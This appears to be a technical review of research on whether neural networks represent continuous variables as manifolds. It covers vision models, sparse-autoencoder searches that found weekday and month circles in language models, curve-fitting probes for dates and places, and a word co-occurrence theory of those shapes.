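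In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The activations for images with the car at different positions formed a string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Moving an activation along the string moved the car in the predicted image. This is evidence that the model uses the string to make its predictions, though it had very little else to represent.

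*Structuring Sparsity* looked for a continuous variable in DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes an activation for each. The researchers rendered twelve 3D objects under a simulated sun whose direction and height they controlled. For all twelve objects, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another tracked the cast shadow. The total strength of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

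This shows that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from the object, but a single direction could represent brightness just as well through its strength. The evidence for a manifold is the researchers' finding that position within the block also follows the degree of illumination. Across DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available, and the researchers conclude that most visual concepts are multidimensional. But a block could also use three dimensions because three separate features often occur together, so this average does not show how many of the concepts are continuous.

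*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the related model DINOv2, proposes a different geometry. An attention head gives each patch a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If those vectors are the corners of a shape, such an average, called a convex combination, can be anywhere inside the shape but never outside it. A layer has several heads, and their outputs add. An activation would then be a sum of points, one from each of several filled-in shapes. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. For example, a patch could be near "rabbit" in a shape whose corners are animals, near "brown" in one for colours and near "fluffy" in one for textures.

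This has the same form as the additive mixture of manifolds, but with solid regions instead of curves. The two proposals coincide for a flat circle, because its scaled-down copies fill a disc, which is convex. They differ for a rippled loop, where a point halfway between two orientations usually lies off the loop and all its scaled copies. Such a point matches no single curve in an image on the manifold view, but is an ordinary mixture on the convex view. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports signs of convex geometry in DINOv2. It also reports that neighbouring patches still form connected neighbourhoods after the researchers remove information about position, which fits either view. The argument from attention also leaves out the other layers of a transformer, which can bend these shapes.

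### Tuned cells in brains

Tuning curves come from neuroscience, and the curve neurons resemble cells in the visual cortex that each prefer edges at one orientation. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the curve neurons with place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. In each case, many neurons with overlapping ranges together represent a continuous variable, which is called a population code.

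People can see differences in position smaller than the spacing of the detectors in their visual system, an ability called hyperacuity. *Structuring Sparsity* cites it as evidence that brains use population codes, reading continuous values from the graded activity of many cells. Brains also cover orientations unevenly, as InceptionV1 does. Henderson and Serences (2021) describe evidence that the visual cortex devotes extra cells to horizontal and vertical edges, that this imbalance grows with age, and that raising kittens among contours of a single orientation changes which orientations their cells prefer. The gaps in InceptionV1 could likewise come from the photographs in its training data, although double curve neurons already explain the part of the gaps that they fill.

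*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) uses a distinction from neuroscience between encoding and decoding manifolds. Each point on an encoding manifold is a neuron, and neighbouring neurons respond to similar stimuli. Each point on a decoding manifold is the whole population's response to one stimulus. The ten curve neurons lie around a ring on an encoding manifold, which supports the neighbour claim. The continuity claim is about the decoding manifold, which could be continuous however few neurons there are.

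Rotating an image and watching the activation move does not settle the continuity claim either, because InceptionV1 is a continuous function of its input pixels and the activation must therefore trace an unbroken path. The activation would move along that path at a fairly even rate if the code were continuous, whereas in a discretised code it would stay near one of a few points and then cross quickly to the next. The broad, overlapping bumps favour an even rate, while the gaps and the sudden jumps in response count against it.

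Even a constant rate would allow two interpretations of the same responses. An arc at 18 degrees excites the neurons for 0 and 36 degrees equally. Later layers might treat this as one arc at 18 degrees or as a partial match to each of two templates. To distinguish these, a researcher could shift the pattern of responses by half a step and check whether the shapes that later layers detect rotate by 18 degrees. *Curve Detectors* makes a causal claim about what in the image makes a neuron fire, but this test would examine how the network uses the neurons' responses.

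## Groups of dictionary features found without labels in language models

The vision studies mostly began with a variable that researchers could control, such as the orientation of an arc. Language models may also represent continuous variables that nobody has thought to vary. Researchers can look for these with sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. They can then check whether the dictionary features fall into groups, and what shape the activations form when reconstructed from a single group.

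### Neighbouring features and feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Each feature has a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. Features with similar meanings had decoder directions at small angles to one another, and a two-dimensional map of these directions showed tight clusters, including for Arabic script.

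Larger dictionaries had more features in each cluster. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way to write computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The features did not form a strict tree, because those from a smaller dictionary could merge as well as split.

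We would expect features to split if a dictionary is dividing up a continuous object. Suppose a dictionary describes points on a circle using one feature at a time. With ten evenly spaced directions, a point can be 18 degrees from the nearest one, which leaves an error of up to 31% of the circle's radius. Twenty directions reduce the worst error to 16%, and forty reduce it to 8%. Adding more directions continues to reduce the error, so there is no correct number of features.

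Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature varies in all directions within d dimensions, and only k dictionary features may be active at once, with k smaller than d, the number needed is at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here t is the length of the activation, ε is the permitted error, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For the circle, d = 2 and k = 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions needed, as in the example. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough. Real dictionaries usually allow dozens of active features, so geometry alone does not force them to split a circle. But Dalili and Mahdavi also show that a common sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, still favors extra directions.

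Bricken and colleagues suggested that manifolds might explain the continued splitting, but their base64 example can be explained without one. One of the three base64 features fires mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text, which are separate categories with nothing in between. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model may have many discrete features in tight clusters, because related features have similar effects on the output. For example, the model should predict much the same next tokens after a letter in base64 as after a digit. A small dictionary would then cover each cluster with one broad feature, and a larger dictionary would separate the features within each cluster.

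If features are discrete, they should eventually stop splitting as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* looked for signs of this in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to a size of 131,072. A match in direction alone would not rule out a manifold, because a finer tiling of a circle always has some feature close to each feature of a coarser one. Some broad features also disappeared as the dictionaries grew and then returned at larger sizes, which is harder to reconcile with endless subdivision.

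Many features in a larger dictionary don't come from splitting features in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had little similarity to any feature in the smaller one. Reconstructions from the smaller dictionary were also worse when those 657 features were active, so the features seem to add information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

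### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features directly. They first needed a definition, because any two unrelated features span a plane, and a cloud of points in a plane is therefore not enough. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

- **The parts are independent.** Knowing a says nothing about b. Their example is latitude and longitude, which often occur together but could be two separate features.
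- **The feature is a mixture.** Its points come from two distributions that never overlap, and at least one of them has fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active at the same time. A circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing the cosine of an angle leaves only two possible values for the sine. If only one coordinate were active at a time, all the points would lie on two straight lines, but no straight line contains more than two points of a circle.

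Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. It is 0 if some rotation makes the parts independent. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

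where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions, v and c define a line, and the index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around any line. The band's half-width is ε times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line, with ε set to 0.1. If many points fit in one band, a lower-dimensional feature is probably active on its own there. Irreducible features therefore have a high S and a low M.

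Neither index tests for continuity. The formula gives a mixture index (M) of about 0.22 for a perfectly even circle and 2/7, or about 0.29, for seven equal, tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon. Engels and colleagues say their definition does not require continuity, although a continuous feature would have a lower mixture index.

The definition also depends on which inputs occur. Latitude and longitude are not quite independent in real text, because people write about some regions much more than others. Two features that a network handles separately could therefore look irreducible just because they are correlated.

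### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues expected a dictionary to split a circle into many features with similar directions, so grouping those features would recover the circle. To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder with ten features on artificial data, points from a circle. The features spread out around the circle, but their individual directions were arbitrary and varied with the random seed. In a second test, with two circles in separate planes, grouping the features recovered both.

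For language models, the search has four steps:

1. Group the dictionary features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Take a large set of activations in which at least one feature of a group is active, and rebuild each from that group alone, with all other features set to zero.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and plot pairs of successive components: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to 4 and 5.
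4. Calculate both indices for each plot and average them.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 dictionary features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and examined plots of roughly 500 of them. Three groups formed clear circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The weekday circle had a separability index (S) of 0.95 bits and a mixture index (M) of 0.475. It looked less reducible than the typical group, although a higher M suggests a more reducible feature, and its M is more than twice that of points spread evenly around a circle.

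When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 groups by S × (1 − M), the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the two scores put the months 105th. The scores help narrow the search, but someone still has to look at the plots and recognise what they show.

For Mistral 7B, they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 features, too many for the same clustering method. They linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each set of features still connected as a group. A cutoff that was too low put almost all the features in one giant group, and one that was too high split the groups up. The weekday group persisted over a fair range of cutoffs in between.

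This produced about 2,700 groups in layer 8. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them and again found circles for weekdays and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible and interesting. Mistral's circles also had some extra points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

### Calendar arithmetic

These plots don't show whether a model uses the circles, so Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B because GPT-2 could answer hardly any of them.

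| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

To intervene, they reduced the activations at the token for the starting day to their top five principal components and fitted a linear probe from those components to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced. They used the probe to move an activation from one day's place on the circle to another's, for example from Monday's to Thursday's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. If the model reads the starting day from the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. They tried every alternative starting day or month for every question, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

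In early layers, moving the point on the circle to a different day had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about that day. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, perhaps because the rest contains a second copy of the day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

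Fitting the probe requires labels, but interventions also worked in the plane that the search had found in Mistral without labels. Engels and colleagues measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the intervention succeeded. At layer 8, the average was −2.58 with a probe fitted to the activations and −2.01 with one fitted inside the plane from the search. When they used the same probes at layer 6, the first left the two answers about level, at 0.03, but the second still gave −2.32. The dictionary apparently found a plane that the model uses in several layers.

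They also placed activations at points all over the disc, from its centre out to twice the circle's radius. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, so the model responds to more than the seven familiar points. This supports the claim that the model uses the circle. It provides little evidence about continuity, because the researchers recorded only which day the model ranked highest, and seven wedges of the disc with sharp borders would give the same result. It also doesn't show how the model gets from the starting day to the answer. The model could rotate around the circle or use ordinary base-10 arithmetic.

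The answers also formed a circle, but PCA alone did not reveal it. Engels and colleagues took Mistral's layer 25 activations at the final token and subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately, which left a clear circle with the answers in order. Other features can therefore hide a manifold in a plain PCA plot.

### How common the circles are

The search found 3 circles among about 500 groups in one model and 2 among about 2,000 in the other. Engels and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for finding so few: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features.

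The clustering can miss manifolds because it finds only those that the dictionary has split into many similar features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. Two features can point in the same direction and never be active together, or be at right angles and always be active together. If a dictionary described a circle in the most compact way, with a few directions at right angles, the clustering would put them in different groups and the circle would never appear in a plot.

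The search may also miss some of the features in a group. In a Mistral dictionary, Dalili and Mahdavi counted 77 features that responded selectively to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the circle of months accounted for only 28% of the total activity of the 77.

Grouping features by co-activation works better than grouping them by decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues used co-activation to search a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B without labels, and recovered groups they already knew about for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. A search that started from a list of concepts would probably have missed it.

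An unfamiliar group is also harder to verify. Twelve months placed at random around a circle would fall in calendar order, clockwise or counterclockwise, about once in 20 million tries, so finding them in order is strong evidence against chance. There is no similar check for a concept with no agreed order, and someone who looks at hundreds of plots will see patterns in some of them by chance.

Groups of randomly chosen features can provide a baseline. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a dictionary of Gemma-2-9B features for simplices, shapes such as triangles whose corners stand for distinct states and whose interior stands for mixtures of them. Thirteen groups qualified for further testing, as did three random groups. Position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did in five of the 13 groups and in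 none of the random ones. Engels and colleagues compared their circles with other groups from the same clustering, but did not report a random baseline.

Multidimensional features appear much more common when researchers use a different kind of dictionary. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary dictionary features with units that add up squared projections onto several directions. Since cos²θ + sin²θ is always 1, one such unit can respond equally to every point on a circle that an ordinary dictionary would split among several features. Dooms and colleagues conclude that multidimensional shapes are "highly prevalent" in language models, but these shapes need not be continuous. One of their examples, a unit for words related to the United States, shows scattered clusters of meanings. They also point out that dictionaries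 tend to reproduce whatever geometry their design assumes. If so, neither the few circles found in GPT-2 and Mistral nor the many shapes found with the newer dictionaries provide a reliable estimate of how many features form manifolds.

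## Fitting curves and surfaces to labelled concepts

The searches in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B started from dictionary features and ended with a concept. Other studies start with a concept that has known values, such as the release years of films. The researcher records an activation for each of many examples and fits a curve or surface to the activations. Knowing the values lets the researcher measure distances and look for gaps, but this method cannot reveal a continuous concept that nobody thought to label.

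### Linear maps of space and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, then trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token. On names they had not seen, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Small nonlinear networks did little better as probes, and sometimes did worse.

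A probe can produce a good map even if the model doesn't contain one. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no direction for each country. A latitude probe could weight each direction by its country's latitude and add them up, giving every city the latitude of its country's centre. The geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model has a real map of places by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would give an error of 50%. In the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% for places in the omitted countries. The probe tended to put these places in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. They considered this weak evidence for a real map, because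 a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that doesn't follow national borders could give the same result.

The direction that a probe finds may also differ from the one the model uses. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. A linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.98, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction along which the model compares them.

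### Distances along a manifold

Linear probes show that a value can be read from the activations, but not what shape the activations form. Modell and colleagues developed a theory of this shape and of what distances on it mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two. For dates, the values are the 365 days of the year arranged in a circle, and the distance between two dates is the number of days between them, going the shorter way round.

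Their first hypothesis is the continuous one-to-one match between values and directions mentioned earlier. Under this hypothesis, the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so dates must form a closed loop, but the loop could still be badly stretched, with January taking up half of it.

The second hypothesis restricts the stretching. For values that are close together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them, and falls as that distance grows:

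cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²), with g′(0) < 0

Here φ(z) is the unit vector for the value z, d is the distance between two values, and g is a smooth function that can remain unknown. Modell and colleagues prove that any path along the manifold then has a length of

√(−2g′(0)) × the length of the same path through the concept

The square root is a constant, so it only sets the unit of measurement. The shortest path along the manifold between two activations therefore gives the distance between their values, up to that unit. The proof has four steps:

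1. For two unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.
2. Every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. For a small distance d, the similarity is then about 1 + g′(0)d².
3. Combining these, the squared straight-line distance is about −2g′(0)d², so the distance itself is about √(−2g′(0)) × d.
4. Any path can be cut into many short steps, and each step on the manifold is the same constant times the matching step in the concept. The error in each step shrinks with the square of its length. Doubling the number of steps therefore divides each error by about four and halves the total, which approaches zero.

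The orientation loop with four coordinates shows why the path has to stay on the manifold. Two arcs 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0, and so do two arcs 180 degrees apart, so the straight-line distance is the same for both pairs. Along the loop, the second pair is three times as far apart, which matches the angles.

The second hypothesis is demanding because it requires the same g to apply everywhere. If a model spaced recent years more widely than early ones, the similarity between two dates would depend on their period as well as on the number of years between them, and the theorem would no longer apply to ordinary years.

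### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. They put colour names and the 365 dates of the year through an OpenAI text-embedding model. For the years of the twentieth century, they used GPT-2 activations rebuilt from the group of dictionary features that Engels and colleagues had found. To estimate distances along each manifold, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points through these links.

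Dates fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the loop and the number of days between two dates. For dates far apart, cosine similarity no longer matched the number of days, but the hypothesis covers only nearby values. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, though the distances between them matched differences in hue only weakly.

The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910. The correlation between the rescaled years and distance along the curve was 0.99.

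This is weaker support than it appears from the number, because any smooth curve becomes evenly spaced if we can relabel the positions along it, and they chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed. In its favour, the formula's only adjustable number is 2019, which has a meaning of its own. A better test would be to check whether later models also stretch the years just before their own release.

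The embeddings matched these simple distances only after PCA had reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often had clear structure too. The method also needs a good deal of manual work. One false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that distorts many of the estimated distances, so researchers often have to remove links by hand.

### Learning which functions a model encodes

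An ordinary linear probe learns to predict a fixed target, such as the release year, from activations. Modell's Manifold Probe (2026) also learns the target. It searches for the functions of the year that are easiest to predict, and these functions determine the shape of the manifold.

In the first stage, it looks for a function f of the value z, a direction w and a constant b that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + penalties

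where xᵢ is the activation for example i, and the penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The probe then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the second stage, it uses linear regression to find the direction uₖ along which activations move as each function fₖ changes. The estimated manifold is

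φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + …

For a flat circle of orientations, the functions would be the sine and cosine of the angle, and the directions would be two axes of the circle's plane.

The method assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the value. Release dates probably violate this assumption, because songs from the 1950s and the 2010s also differ in genre, and the fitted curve would include such differences.

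Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Both sets came from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Modell trained the probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The most readable function for time was close to the year itself, and the one for places was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

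Many less obvious functions were readable too. Modell rotated the first five time functions and the first 32 place functions to make each near zero for most values. The five rotated time functions, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, only roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Many of the rotated place functions picked out single US states.

A linear readout could isolate Texas or Ohio if the activations lay on a surface that bends strongly enough, or if the model had a separate yes-or-no direction for each state, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raised for countries. The fitted surface would be smooth in either case, because the probe fits only smooth functions. A researcher could tell the two apart by checking how well the activations predict a town's position within its own state.

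Modell also tested whether Llama 2-7b uses the time manifold. He took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and wrote prompts for the model to complete with the release year. At the last token of the title, he added the vector for a target year, multiplied by 100. He did this for 70 target years at each of 32 layers, and measured the probability that the model would answer within two years of the target.

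The interventions raised this probability, most strongly around layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Targets in the 1950s also made the model less likely to answer with a year. The results support the use claim, since different points on the curve push the answer towards different years. However, the interventions were compared only with runs without any intervention, so the results do not show whether a curve works better than a single straight direction running from early to late years.

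### Gaps between labelled values

A fitted curve is continuous by construction, even if the activations are not. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined this problem for the days of the week. A smooth ring fitted to the seven days' average activations passes between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model ever produces an activation there.

They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}" shifted activations towards the neighbouring day, as Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral 7B, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. These results remove most of the earlier evidence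 that the weekday circle is continuous.

Concepts with many values provide better evidence. If the 365 dates formed a few tight clusters, distance along the loop would jump at the gaps instead of growing steadily with the number of days. The correlation of 0.97 makes large gaps unlikely, at least in the few dimensions that Modell and colleagues kept. Release dates are even more densely sampled, but the activations are noisier. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe could predict release dates from Llama-2 7B's activations with an R² of 0.79, which is too imprecise to reveal gaps of a year or two.

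### Comparing candidate shapes

Researchers can also propose several shapes and see which fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned this into a general method. Each candidate shape specifies a distance between every pair of labels. For a circle, this is the straight-line distance between two points on its edge, so 31 December is close to 1 January. The method places the labels at points with these distances and uses linear regression to map activations to those points. It then calculates the stress on examples held out from the fit:

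S = Σ (distance between mapped activations − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

Both sums are over all pairs of examples, and lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and separate clusters. Their prompts described three people and asked a question about them, for example who was the first to take a bus. These shapes fitted best in Llama 3.2 3B:

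| Information in the prompt | Question | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Who was first? | Circle |
| Dates | Who did it in a given season? | Clusters |
| Durations | Whose event ends first? | Logarithmic line |
| Frequencies, from daily to every few years | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line |
| Historical events on people's birthdays | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle |
| Times of day | Who was the most recent? | Circle |

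The results were similar in Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and larger Llama models. The two results for dates suggest that the shape depends on the question as well as the concept. The logarithmic lines are less informative because, as Tiblias and colleagues point out, the durations and frequencies in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically.

The fits are better than chance. Shuffling the labels lowered the score for durations, −log S, from above 2 to about 0.5. But several shapes often fit almost equally well. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the two circles scored 2.27 and 2.21, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and the clusters 0.46. Cross-validation could not reliably separate the best shape from the next few, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times. One shape then scored clearly best on nearly every task. With that many repetitions, however, a tiny but consistent difference becomes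 statistically significant.

They suggest that models may build several valid representations of the same concept. A simpler possibility is that there is one curve, which winds through many dimensions and looks like a circle in one linear projection and a semicircle in another. The method searches for a projection that resembles the candidate shape, so it could find both. If so, the selected shape describes only the projection that fits best.

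To test whether the model uses these subspaces, they added noise to the activations for dates. Noise in two dimensions that the method found lowered Llama's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs information from those two dimensions, but this test cannot show that it needs the circle.

Which shape fits best also depends on which shapes are tried. Earlier work had described numbers in language models as a helix. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, fitted shapes to two-digit addition and multiplication in three models. Their candidates included a helix, a torus and a "ribbon", which is a helix whose radius changes with the value. Of 1,457 fits, the ribbon was best in 1,208, the torus in 230 and the plain helix in two. The helix is a special case of the ribbon, so the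 earlier description was incomplete rather than wrong. A shape they didn't try might fit better than the ribbon.

### Levels and magnitudes

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for manifolds of ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages.

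| Quantity | Components needed | Best score of a linear probe on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–100% accuracy |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

They conclude that bracket depth and table columns form one-dimensional manifolds and that numeric magnitude forms no coherent manifold. But they count the components each set needs, which measures extrinsic dimension. A set that needs only one component is nearly a straight line, while a curve of intrinsic dimension 1 can need several, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does. So needing two or three components for indentation is not evidence against a curve.

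The bracket result is also less clear than it looks. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 was far from all of them. One component could capture most of this variance even if the model distinguished little more than "outside all brackets" from "inside". But some dictionary features responded most at particular depths, so the model probably distinguishes more than these two cases.

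For numeric magnitude, the averages were in no clear order. None of the 20 dictionary features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it in any layer checked. A linear probe could still partly recover the magnitude, so values can be decodable even when no ordered curve dominates the activations. A smaller ordered component may still exist, because PCA on averages would also pick up differences in how numbers of different sizes are used (four-digit numbers are often years).

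### Shapes that belong to another concept

Fitting to a label can also produce a convincing shape because the label is related to a different concept that the model represents. In 23 × 17 = 391, the answer's final digit depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle fitted to that digit could come from the model's representation of 21.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this by listing related concepts in advance, removing the directions that encode them, and fitting the shape again. They call a shape "owned" if its advantage over a simple smooth curve increases after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing, 81% had inherited shapes. The shape for the final digit of a product was inherited in all 30 tests. This is partly due to arithmetic, because the average activation for each final digit is a weighted average of the averages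 for the products that end in it.

Removing the dimensions that a shape occupied changed the correct answer's score by a set amount about as often for inherited shapes (42% of cases) as for owned ones (41%). Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations had a readable value, a well-supported shape that the concept owned, and a measurable effect on the answer.

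## Predicting the shapes from word co-occurrence

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months in language models to the tendency of words for nearby times or places to appear near each other in text. This tendency holds for months, years and US states, and Karkada and colleagues use it to derive formulas for the shapes. Modell and colleagues had assumed that the similarity of two nearby activations depends only on the distance between their values. Karkada and colleagues make a similar assumption about word counts, which anyone can check before looking at a network.

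### From word counts to vectors

The theory is about word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often pairs of words appear close together. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which i and j appear within a few words of each other. For unrelated words, P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

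M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The co-occurrence measure is 0 for unrelated words, 2/3 for words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict, and −2 for words that never appear together. It approximates the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), which Levy and Goldberg connected to word2vec in 2014.

The values of M for all pairs of words form a large square table, or matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, here one per word, that changes only in scale when we multiply it by the matrix. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. In earlier work, Karkada and other co-authors had shown that word2vec gives word i approximately the coordinates

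w(i) = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of M, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their eigenvalues. An embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the top 300. If it kept all of them, and none of the eigenvalues were negative, the dot product of two words' vectors would equal M(i, j) exactly. To predict the shape that the months form, we therefore need the eigenvectors of a table of word counts.

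### Waves around the year

Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. Then each row of the 12-by-12 co-occurrence table is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

A small example shows why. Let the value of M be 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for each of its two neighbours, and 0 for all other months. Take a wave that completes k cycles in a year, so that month j has the value cos(πkj/6). Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with that value plus half the sum of its neighbours' values. Since cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, the neighbours' values add up to 2 cos(πk/6) times the month's own. The result is

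[1 + cos(πk/6)] · cos(πkj/6)

This is the original wave multiplied by its eigenvalue, 1 + cos(πk/6). The same calculation works for sines, so most values of k have two waves, a cosine and a sine.

| Cycles per year (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Number of waves | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because neighbouring months have similar values on them, so their contributions add up. The wave with k = 0 gives every month the same coordinate, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The first two principal components are the sine and cosine that complete one cycle a year, and plotting them puts the months on a circle in calendar order. The next two components complete two cycles a year and produce the ripples. A three-dimensional plot can show only one of these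 two alongside the first pair, and the result is a saddle shaped like a Pringles crisp.

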